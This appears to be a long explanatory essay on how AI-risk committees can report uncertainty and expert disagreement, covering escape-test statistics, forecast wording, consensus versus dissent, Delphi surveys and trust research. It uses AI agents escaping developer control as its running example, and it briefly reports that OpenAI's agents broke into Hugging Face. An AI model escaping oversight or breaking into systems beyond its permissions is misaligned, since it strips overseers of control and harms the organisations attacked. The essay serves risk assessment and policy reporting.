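If engineers test an AI agent 20 times and it never escapes, they can truthfully write, "We found no evidence that the agent can escape." But an agent that escapes in 10% of attempts would still have about a 12% chance of passing all 20 tests (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times), so the engineers can also truthfully write, "We cannot rule out that the agent escapes one time in ten." The first sentence puts the burden on worried people to show that the agent is dangerous, while the second puts it on the developer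 to show that the agent is safe.

Readers learn more from the number of tests than from either phrase. To rule out an escape rate of 5% or more at the usual 95% confidence level, the engineers would need 59 tests in a row without an escape. Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the tests. "No evidence" can also mean that nobody looked, so reports should never use the phrase without describing the search.

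| Phrase | Who seems to have to prove their case | What the drafter should add |
|---|---|---|
| "No evidence of escape" | People who warn of danger | The number of tests and the smallest escape rate they could detect |
| "Cannot rule out escape" | People who claim the agent is safe | The highest escape rate that fits the results |
| "Escape is plausible" | People who dismiss the danger | How it would happen and how likely it is |
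| "The agent could escape" | Unclear | The conditions and the probability |

"Plausible" is the hardest of these to interpret. It may mean that experts can describe how something would happen, or that they think it has a fair chance of happening. An expert can describe in detail how a particular lottery ticket might win, even though it is very unlikely to. A drafter who means only that experts can describe how something would happen should write "we know of a way this could happen" and then give the probability separately.

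These phrases also complicate Betz's recommendation that experts say "we have not been able to refute", a hedge they can state with near certainty. The AI companies that "could not rule out" help with biological weapons could be just as certain of that statement, but it supported extra safeguards because the companies had put the burden of proof on showing safety.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

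The sentence "AI agents could cause a serious loss-of-control incident within five years" leaves out almost everything a minister needs. A committee could replace it with this invented version:

"If developers keep giving AI agents internet access under the safeguards used in December 2026, there is about a 10% chance that, by 31 December 2031, agents will act outside their developer's control for at least 24 hours and cause at least $1 billion of damage. We have low confidence in this estimate because the evidence comes from laboratory tests and a few incidents, and our members' estimates ranged from 4% to 25%."

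The thresholds of 24 hours and $1 billion replace the phrase "serious loss-of-control incident". Budescu and colleagues recommend this precision because readers of a vague forecast may disagree about what event it describes as well as how likely that event is. They cite an IPCC sentence about a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation, which does not specify how large or how abrupt. The thresholds are value choices, and stating them lets readers see those choices.

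The condition about safeguards matters because the forecast might lead governments to require better ones. If they do and no incident follows, nobody can fairly call the committee alarmist. A fixed date also prevents the five years from restarting whenever someone quotes the report.

A minister with a 5% threshold can see that the committee's estimate supports action and that at least one member's does not. How a committee should combine its members' figures is a separate problem. The committee breaks the IPCC's rule against giving a likelihood without high confidence, but it states that its confidence is low and gives the reasons.

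For a one-page summary, the committee could shorten the forecast to "about a 10% chance by the end of 2031 (low confidence)", as long as the definition of the incident appears on the same page. Anyone can then check in January 2032 whether the incident happened. One result cannot show whether 10% was the right figure, but if a committee publishes 50 separate forecasts at 10%, about five should come true.

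## Reporting agreement and disagreement among experts

Ten members of an imaginary committee on AI each estimate, without conferring, the chance of the $1 billion incident in the forecast above. Their answers are 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. The committee then has to tell a minister what its experts think.

### Ten answers and two averages

The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 4%, and the mean is 12.25%. A minister who requires testing when a risk exceeds 5% would require it only if given the mean. On the IPCC's scale, the median is "very unlikely" and the mean is "unlikely".

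Both averages are correct. The median shows where the middle of the committee stands, while the mean is the right figure for a minister who thinks each of the ten members is equally likely to be right.

The mean depends heavily on a few people. The member who said 50% contributes 5 of the 12.25 points, and without that member the mean would be about 8%. The median has the opposite fault, since it would stay at 4% even if the four most worried members all changed their answers to 99%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds by taking the tenth root of the product of all ten, which gives 5.1%, almost exactly at the minister's threshold.

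A drafter who has seen the answers can therefore choose the policy by choosing the average. To prevent this, the committee can settle on a method before anyone submits an estimate, or print both averages with the answers behind them. A fair version might read:

"Ten members estimated the chance of this incident by 31 December 2031. They answered 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. The median is 4% and the mean is about 12%. Five estimates are below the government's 5% threshold for testing, one is at it and four are above it."

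The members' reasons, also invented here, could follow in a small table.

| Estimate | Members | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–3% | 5 | Companies will notice escaped agents and stop them within hours |
| 5–10% | 2 | Some agents will stay loose for days, but few will do costly damage |
| 20–50% | 3 | Companies will give agents access to payment and power systems before safeguards improve |

This version has no verbal label because no single label fits every member. Seven could accept "very unlikely" and nine could accept "unlikely". A panel of several hundred would need a bar chart instead of a list.

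### Four ways to report a divided panel

Range-of-views reporting presents each expert position and the reasons for it. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report has a page of this kind. Under consensus reporting, the committee would publish only what all ten members accept. On this question, they could agree only that an incident is possible and no more likely than not, which is true but almost useless to the minister.

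The committee could also publish a majority text in which seven members state that the chance is 10% or less, with a dissenting note signed by the other three. Or it could ask hundreds of outside experts the same question and publish the distribution of their answers.

| Method | What readers learn | What stays hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | What every member accepts | Minority views and the reasons for them | Long negotiation, often ending in weak wording |
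| Range of views | The main positions and the case for each | How common each position is, unless the committee counts | Readers have to weigh the positions themselves |
| Majority text with signed dissent | The main view, who rejects it and why | Differences within the majority | Dissenters are exposed, and critics can quote the dissent alone |
| Survey distribution | How many experts gave each answer | Why they gave it and how much thought they put in | Many experts do not reply, and wording affects the answers |

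One report can use several of these methods. The ten members might all agree on what happened in a laboratory test, differ widely in their forecasts, and split seven to three on whether the evidence is good enough to justify publishing a forecast.

### The case for consensus

Governments find it hard to dismiss a statement that every member of a committee has signed, especially if rival governments nominated the members. Such a statement is also easier to use than ten competing paragraphs. It offers some protection against selective quotation, because everyone has to quote the same words. If the committee publishes all ten estimates instead, a lobbyist can quote the 0.5% and a campaigner the 50%, and both can truthfully attribute the figure to a government expert.

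Bommasani argues that AI policy has lacked any process for reaching this kind of agreement. Researchers produce evidence and the International AI Safety Report gathers it, but nobody was responsible for working out what AI scientists as a group accept. Before the UN panel existed, Bommasani proposed that NeurIPS, an AI research conference that more than 16,000 people attended in 2024, take on that job.

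The IPCC is the model for reporting agreement and disagreement among experts. As Bommasani describes it, governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau selects authors for their expertise while balancing regions, genders and disciplines. The authors discuss the evidence until they agree, without voting. If they cannot agree, they may describe alternative interpretations, and the report can include comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misstates the science.

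Bommasani suggests that NeurIPS start on a smaller scale, with a working group that meets throughout the year, a track for papers that survey opinion or reconcile conflicting studies, and conference debates accompanied by polls of researchers. Possible subjects include which tests of AI models are reliable and whether laws should single out models by the computing power used to train them, as the Biden administration did with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and others would combine them with further measures.

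These subjects suit consensus because they depend mostly on technical knowledge. Two scientists can agree on what a test measures while disagreeing about how much testing the law should require. Bommasani argues that AI researchers are not too divided for consensus, because they can often agree on a method before they agree on a result. For example, the 2025 International AI Safety Report found broad agreement that experts should judge openly released models by their "marginal" risk, the risk they add to what already exists, though experts disagreed about how large that risk is.

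The choice of NeurIPS is harder to defend. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference depends heavily on AI industry funding, but believes it can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. However, a biased consensus on computing thresholds would matter more than a biased review of one paper, because it could determine which companies a law covers.

### What consensus can leave out

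Bommasani also concedes that consensus can obscure extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about those possibilities. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues made this criticism in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They argued that the IPCC had already convinced governments that climate science was credible, so governments now needed a full account of the uncertainty more than further agreement. In their view, consensus had drawn attention to the expected outcomes, and the numbers for those outcomes had become fixed in policymakers' minds.

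The main example in the text that Grist published is the IPCC's 2007 forecast that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. Most of that range came from processes that scientists could model, namely water expanding as it warmed, glaciers melting outside the polar regions and ice sheets responding gradually. The range left out the possibility of ice sheets sliding into the sea much faster because scientists could not agree on how to model it. A coastal planner could easily have mistaken 59 cm for the worst case.

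A letter to *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of misleading statements, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the danger. The IPCC's summary did warn that it could not exclude a sea-level rise above 59 cm, but it gave no number for the larger rise, and a planner designing a sea wall can do very little without one. Oppenheimer had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, and IEEE Spectrum reported in its introduction to an interview with him that the panel sometimes omitted hotly debated items to get its main points across.

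The same thing could happen in a report on AI. If a committee agreed on the likely cost of AI-assisted fraud but not on the cost of a loss of control, it might publish a total for "AI-related losses" that covered only fraud. The committee should state next to the total what it left out and why, and print separate estimates from members willing to give one.

The fear of overstating a threat, which Oreskes described among environmental scientists, can also lead them to understate it. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007), James Hansen argued that scientists' reticence was holding back warnings of a large rise in sea level, and called for a panel of leading scientists to issue a prompt report in plain language. In a 2013 paper, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". They found that climate assessments had underpredicted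 some important changes and overpredicted less often.

AI panels may not err in the same direction. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, AI specialists gave a much higher probability of extinction than superforecasters did. A committee of people who chose careers in AI safety could negotiate a text that overstates the risk, and every member might still think it was moderate.

### False balance

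A drafter who is anxious not to suppress minority views can create false balance by giving two positions equal space when the experts or the evidence are not evenly divided. If the ten-member committee printed one paragraph by the member who said 0.5% and one by the member who said 50%, readers might assume an even split, or average the two and get about 25%, which is twice the committee's mean and six times its median.

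Public debate about AI often pairs experts with opposite views. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, opens with two prominent AI researchers. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. The median researcher in Grace and colleagues' survey fell between these extremes, so an audience that heard only from these two would miss the views of most of the field.

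Counting how many experts hold each view helps with forecasts, but it is a poor way to treat established facts. Investigators have records of what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, so a report does not need to include a sceptic's doubts about whether the break-in took place unless the sceptic has found something wrong with the records. Any estimate of the chance of a similar attack next year is a forecast, so the range of expert opinion is useful there.

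A drafter also should not drop a view because few people hold it, since a lone member may have seen test results that the others have not. If nine members put a risk at 1% and one puts it at 50%, the mean is 5.9%, and that one member has moved it above the minister's threshold. The report should say that the high estimate comes from one of the ten members and explain that person's reasoning in enough detail for readers to judge it.

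### What a large panel can show

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to collect expert judgments on a wide range of AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. This removes some disagreements caused by misread questions and makes it harder for a famous participant to sway the rest.

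The study recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. From a list of 24 risks, each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new AI-specific safeguards, and once assuming that they would adopt practical, cost-effective ones.

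With no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With practical safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, and the estimates for five risks stayed above 10%.

These averages are means, so they have the same problem as the ten-member committee's mean of 12.25%, which is above 10% although only three members gave a figure above 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is where a mean leaves out the most information. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average and doesn't show that most experts gave answers within that range. Anyone who quotes "21.5%" should add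 the median and the share of experts above 10%, both of which researchers can calculate from the public data.

Older surveys have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk within 100 years was 14.4%, while individual answers ranged from effectively zero to near certainty.

The definition of catastrophe also makes experts' estimates hard to compare. In the Delphi study, it covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to things such as democracy and privacy. If a million deaths and $100 billion were equally bad, each death would count for $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equally severe across kinds of harm. One expert's 20% could therefore be mostly a forecast of an expensive cyberattack and another's mostly a forecast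 of mass death, and a minister would want to know which.

### Finding out what experts disagree about

A drafter should find out why two estimates differ before printing them side by side. The table lists questions that can distinguish between the usual causes.

| Disagreement over | Question to put to both experts | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Current facts | "Did the agent leave the test environment?" | Checking the logs or repeating the test |
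| Definitions | "Would a six-hour escape count as loss of control?" | An agreed definition, or two separate terms |
| Causes | "Would closer monitoring have stopped the agent?" | Experiments |
| Forecasts | "How much access will companies give agents by 2031?" | Time, or earlier signs that both experts accept |
| Values | "How high must the risk be before you would require testing?" | Negotiation or a vote |

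Definitions should come first, since two people picturing different events are likely to disagree about the rest. The drafter can then ask both experts to break their estimates into steps. The committee members who said 2% and 30% might both think there is an 80% chance that companies will give agents wide access to outside systems, and a 50% chance that some agent will then escape. If the first member thinks an escaped agent has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.05, or 2%. If the second puts that last chance at 75%, the result is 30%. They disagree only about what happens after an escape, so the committee can commission research on how quickly companies detect and stop an escaped agent.

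Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, attempted this kind of diagnosis on a large scale. They used three language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from transcripts of 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme whose guests include many AI researchers and executives. The models then compared optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for "root" differences, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. The table shows the kinds of premise on which the two sides differed.

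| Premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4%* |

*Share of all differences, including those that depend on another difference.

Guests often discussed current facts but seldom disagreed about them. In the debate on existential risk, facts made up 38.6% of the premises but only 19.0% of the root differences. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to develop countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks that controlling a superintelligent system forever is as impossible as building a perpetual motion machine, and that humanity would get no second chance after a failure. A report would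 be wrong to say that they differ over how much they value human survival.

In the debate over AI companions, only about a quarter of the opposing pairs of conclusions contradicted each other, compared with 82% on existential risk, so the two sides were often talking about different things. Eugenia Kuyda argued on the podcast that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measured benefits but doubted that contact with a machine could substitute for contact with a person. More data on loneliness would not resolve that disagreement.

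Koçak and colleagues had relatively few conclusions about relationships, and the greater weight of values and definitions in that debate was not statistically significant. Speakers also leave many values unstated, so the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them, which suggests the extraction was reliable, but podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts. The results also concern what guests expect AI to do, and arguments over whether to halt AI development would probably involve values more often.

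Lack of knowledge may also explain some disagreement. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering, and 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Of the respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

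Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from rejecting its arguments. The evidence for this is thin. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. That correlation could also have other explanations, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about AI safety, and those who work on it know its vocabulary. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance were the main cause, a good explanation should have had more effect, although one short passage is a weak test.

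The survey also shows that a single percentage can mislead. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Campaigners and industry lobbyists could each quote only the figure that suits them, so a fair report would give both.

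A panel can also sort its disagreements into those about facts and those about values. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They consider disputes about vulnerability largely factual, because better evidence could resolve them. But it is largely a question of values whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers' AI agents do. More data would not settle that question, so a government that commissions another study to answer it will probably waste its money.

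### Recording dissent in a company's report

Experts inside AI companies also disagree, often about models that the public is about to use. Companies usually publish a model report that describes the safety tests for each major release, but the public sees one official conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. One of its 28 criteria covers disagreement. At a minimum, a company should state whether there was any notable disagreement or uncertainty about the results, and say so explicitly if there was none. For full credit, it should also summarise the dispute and explain how the company dealt with it.

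The standard includes sample text in which three of the eight core members of an invented company's safety team object to rating a model "Medium Risk". One is more worried by what testers observed than by their numerical results, and wants a higher rating as a precaution. Another thinks the company has not tried hard enough to imitate well-funded attackers, and asks for four to six more weeks of testing. The third expects the model to improve faster after release than the company has forecast, and wants to plan for it to cross a danger threshold within three months.

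Three outside experts then review the case for three days. They back the company's rating by two votes to one but call the objections "technically sound and requiring some redress". After two days of discussion, the chief executive and the head of safety keep the rating but decide to re-test the model sooner and monitor its use more closely. The company sends the whole record to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States.

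This is much more useful than "some staff raised concerns". Readers learn how many people objected, what each wanted, who made the decision and what changed as a result. They can also see that the first objection is about how to weigh evidence, the second is about how much evidence is enough, and the third is a forecast that anyone can check three months later.

The format has some gaps. Colleagues could easily identify three dissenters on a team of eight, so dissenters should be able to choose whether the company describes their position in detail. Because the company writes the summary, dissenters should also approve the wording of their own objections. An independent person should pick the outside reviewers, since the company could probably find two who agreed with it.

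Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the standard with the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. None of the three met the criterion of stating concretely what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether dissenters wanted a stricter rule or thought the company had broken its own rule.

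A government committee could adapt the format for its ten estimates: "Three members dissent from the finding that the chance is 10% or less. They expect agents to gain access to payment systems before companies can reliably detect an escape. They would lower their estimates if companies detected 95% of staged escapes within an hour." The majority could then test whether companies meet that detection rate.

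### Choosing the panel

The results of all these methods depend on who is on the panel. If the government replaced the committee members who said 30% and 50% with two people who thought the chance was 1%, the mean would fall from 12.25% to 4.45% and the median from 4% to 1.5%. Both would then be below the minister's threshold, though nothing about AI agents would have changed.

Field's results suggest that such a swap could easily happen by accident. Field asked respondents how much they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. A government that recruited only from safety institutes would hear a very different consensus from one that recruited only from companies. The averages are rough, because about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed responded,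 and only around ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most from a single fellowship programme.

The Delphi panel was larger but also partly self-selected. Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to suggest colleagues and let others nominate themselves. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. This ensured that they knew the subject, but people who think AI risks are exaggerated seldom build careers around them. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

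A committee can reduce these problems by choosing members with expertise in each part of a question. For the $1 billion incident, security engineers know most about whether agents can escape, economists and insurers about what the damage would cost, and experienced forecasters about how to turn this information into a probability. The committee should publish its selection rules and members' names, and report each group's estimates separately if they differ. Company employees could give evidence and answer questions without voting on the final text.

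Governments often try to be fair by appointing well-known people from each side of a debate. This is a good way to find hidden assumptions and hear the best arguments, but it means the balance of views on the panel doesn't show how opinion is divided among experts in general. If a minister appoints five people who fear a loss of control and five who dismiss that risk, the report should not say that "experts are evenly divided".

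## What stating uncertainty and disagreement does to public trust

A committee that publishes ten estimates ranging from 0.5% to 50% is being honest, but it may worry that the public will stop listening. Psychologists have tested whether this happens in dozens of experiments, and the results depend on what the committee tells people. It might give a numerical range, such as "about 10% (between 4% and 25%)". It might admit uncertainty only in words, as in "about 10%, though it could be somewhat higher or lower". Or it might report a disagreement, such as "some of our members think the chance is far lower". Researchers often call all three "communicating uncertainty", but readers respond to them differently.

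### Ranges and admissions in words

Much of the evidence on ranges comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an estimate of 1,484,000 people out of work. One version gave only this estimate, another added a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third instead added that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower".

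Participants then rated how much they trusted the number and the people who wrote the report. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale, followed by the effect across all four online experiments, in standard deviations.

| Version | Trust in number | Trust in source | Overall effect, number | Overall effect, source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 | – | – |
| Estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
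| Estimate and verbal admission | 3.51 | 4.19 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Adding a range slightly reduced trust in the number and barely affected trust in the source. Admitting uncertainty in words reduced trust in the number more than three times as much. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a range is precise enough that people don't see it as a sign of incompetence. No format in any of the experiments significantly raised trust.

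The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty about a fall in unemployment. Readers who saw "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" trusted the number about as much as readers who saw 116,000 alone. Trust dropped by about half a point when the text gave only the range or put "±99,000" after the estimate. The word "estimated" didn't lower trust, probably because readers who saw it thought the number was just as certain as readers who didn't. In the fourth experiment, the "±" format didn't significantly lower trust. An estimate followed by a range is still the safest choice, because readers in both experiments trusted it about as much as the estimate alone.

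That fourth experiment used a more divisive subject, migration from the European Union, and 1,050 people chosen to match the UK population by age, gender and region. Admitting the uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.62 points, but no format lowered trust in the civil servants responsible for it. People who disliked immigration trusted the number less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else. This is encouraging for AI experts, because many of their readers already have strong opinions.

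On 15 October 2019, the BBC showed visitors to its website one of three versions of a real news story, which gave the unemployment rate as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 readers in the final sample, who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure was a little less certain, but they trusted the figure, the statisticians and the journalist as much as other readers did. Nearly three quarters were men, and people who stop to answer a university's survey may trust statisticians more than most people do. The only verbal sign of uncertainty tested was the word "estimated", so the results don't show how readers respond to more explicit admissions.

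In the third experiment, the top of the range was nearly 13 times the bottom. An AI committee's range of 4% to 25% may be much wider than the BBC's, but its top is only about six times its bottom. The ten members' full range, from 0.5% to 50%, spans a factor of 100, and readers might well take that as an admission that nobody knows.

### Forecasts and other countries

Statisticians can measure unemployment, while AI risk judgments are mostly forecasts. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested both measured and forecast figures early in the COVID-19 pandemic. They first told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught the disease needed hospital care. Adding "range between 10% and 34%" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale. Trust in the source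 fell by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. Admitting uncertainty in words lowered trust in the number by 0.26 and trust in the source by 0.12. The range lowered trust in the number more in South Korea than elsewhere, and Kerr and colleagues could not explain why.

They then gave 2,309 people in Britain either the average number of deaths per day in the past week (555, with a range of 439 to 698) or a forecast for the coming week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Including the range did not significantly change trust in either number or its source. The verbal admission of uncertainty lowered trust in both numbers but not in the source. These results may not apply to longer-term forecasts, such as one for 2031, because the study only tested a forecast for the next week. Kerr and colleagues also cite a study in which people who saw a forecast of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed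 less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* and found that stating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Twenty-three of the studies individually found no effect. According to Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data. A scientific meta-analysis* (2026), even the supposedly certain version in 18 of the studies contained a word such as "about" or "maybe". This flaw could have made real effects harder to detect. But the result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws, and van der Bles and colleagues had found that readers barely notice such words.

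An average effect close to zero can also result from opposite reactions that cancel out. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes earlier studies in which ranges made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of participants and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. A committee that gives a range should therefore expect some readers to think worse of it, even if average trust hardly changes.

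*A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) found that ranges and similar expressions of imprecision did not significantly affect credibility, but made attitudes towards the message less favourable by 0.15 standard deviations. The estimate for attitudes is based on only three results. Stating uncertainty also lowered credibility by 0.15 standard deviations in countries whose cultures are uncomfortable with uncertainty, but not elsewhere. This evidence is weak because most of the samples from those countries came from a single study, but a UN panel that writes for every country should still test its wording in more than one country.

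### When experts disagree

Reporting a disagreement looks riskier than giving a range. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications describing 68 experiments with 38,947 participants. It sorts the experiments by the type of uncertainty participants read about. The table counts the publications that reported a positive or negative overall effect. "Positive" means people believed the message more, found it more credible or were more willing to follow its advice.

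| What people read | Positive effect | Negative effect |
|---|---|---|
| An error range or probability | 7 | 0 |
| A known gap in knowledge | 6 | 7 |
| A reminder that science may change its mind | 2 | 1 |
| Disagreement among experts or studies | 0 | 17 |

The table counts results but doesn't show how large they were. Gustafson and Rice warn that many of the samples were very small and that journals may have left out studies that found nothing. Guo and colleagues averaged the effect sizes and found that disagreement made attitudes less favourable by only 0.12 standard deviations and had no significant effect on credibility. Gustafson and Rice had also tested all four types on 2,247 Americans in *The effects of uncertainty frames in three science communication topics* (2019). Disagreement had some negative effects when the subject was climate change, but none when it was labels on genetically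 modified food or the hazards of machinery.

Some of the loss of trust is reasonable. A range leaves the central estimate unchanged, but an expert's dissent is evidence that the estimate is wrong. If three of ten engineers say a bridge is unsafe, drivers ought to be less sure that it is safe. Likewise, readers who become less sure of a committee's finding because three members reject it have understood the report correctly. The committee has no right to keep them confident by leaving the dissent out.

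A panel can choose how to describe dissent among its members. Gustafson and Rice point to evidence that people dislike conflict more than ambiguity. They also describe an experiment on vaccines and autism in which a caveat, with information about where most of the evidence lay, made people think scientists were more certain and less divided. Both findings favour a joint statement with a count, such as this invented one: "All ten of us agree that the evidence cannot settle this yet. Five of us put the chance below 5%, one at 5% and four above it, mainly because we disagree about how quickly companies would catch an escaped agent." Readers learn as much about the split as they would from a quarrel between two named members, and also that the members agree about why they differ.

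Even a careful description will not persuade everyone. In another experiment that Gustafson and Rice describe, reading that scientists disagreed about vaccine safety made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents more opposed. People who already think AI risk is hype may read any dissent as proof they were right.

### Telling people that experts agree

If disagreement weakens a message, reporting agreement might strengthen it. Climate campaigners have long cited the agreement of at least 97% of the peer-reviewed literature that humans are causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) measured the effect of telling people about such agreement. Its 10,527 participants first guessed what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and the average guess was 85%. One group then read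 that 97% agree, and a control group did not. The table shows the difference between the groups afterwards, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 |

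The message corrected people's idea of what scientists think, shifted their own beliefs slightly and probably did not change their support for policy. The first effect was the largest, but part of it may be people repeating a number they had just read. The result for policy support is not surprising, since someone can accept that humans are warming the planet and still think a proposed carbon tax costs too much.

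A third group also read that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis, but this did not increase their worry, support for action or belief in a crisis. Participants had already guessed 84%, so they had little to learn. The study also suggests that 88% may be too low to have an effect, because even a little perceived dissent can weaken such messages.

AI experts are nowhere near 88% agreement on the most serious risks. A claim that "scientists agree" about extinction would be false, and a journalist could easily find this out by calling a dissenter. The climate message works because the agreement is real, researchers have measured it, and the public underestimates it. A committee on AI would have to establish all three before using the same method. It might be able to do this for a narrow statement, such as that current safeguards failed to contain a particular group of agents. It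 would first need a survey with a good response rate, and a poll like Field's, which covered 111 people, would not be enough.

Researchers disagree about whether consensus messages backfire among people who distrust scientists. Gustafson and Rice cite an experiment in which higher agreement among scientists reduced such people's support for environmental policy, perhaps because near-unanimity looked like collusion. In the 27-country experiment, people with little trust in climate scientists revised their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because their first guesses were further off. Both results can be true, because people can correct their estimate of the consensus without supporting a policy.

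### Humble scientists

An expert can also show uncertainty by admitting ignorance or a change of mind. Psychologists call the awareness that one's beliefs may be wrong "intellectual humility". *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists and their research* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of it with 2,034 participants.

In one study, 317 people read about Susan Moore, an invented scientist with a new treatment for long COVID. In the humble version, a colleague said that Moore was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In the arrogant version, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A neutral version had neither remark. Readers rated the humble Moore's trustworthiness at 6.43 out of 7, the neutral Moore's at 6.17 and the arrogant Moore's at 5.62. The difference between humble and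 neutral was not statistically significant, but it was in the next study, which was about a psychologist. In a later study about a climate scientist, 36% of people who read the humble version asked for information on switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% of those who read the arrogant version.

In these studies, other people vouched for the scientist's humility, which experts can't arrange for themselves. In the fifth study, 679 Americans read an interview in which a scientist discussed the benefits of a break from social media. The scientist showed personal humility, explained the limits of the methods, explained the limits of the results or did none of these. Trust in the scientist was about the same in all four versions. Belief in the research was 5.39 out of 7 in the neutral version and 5.32 with personal humility, but it fell to 5.02 when the scientist explained the limits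 of the methods and to 4.89 when the scientist explained the limits of the results.

Research with serious limits deserves less belief than research without them, so if the limits were real, Koetke and colleagues are wrong to describe the last two results as backfiring. An AI committee is likely to lose trust if it sounds arrogant, but may gain little by sounding humble rather than neutral.

### When a confident claim proves wrong

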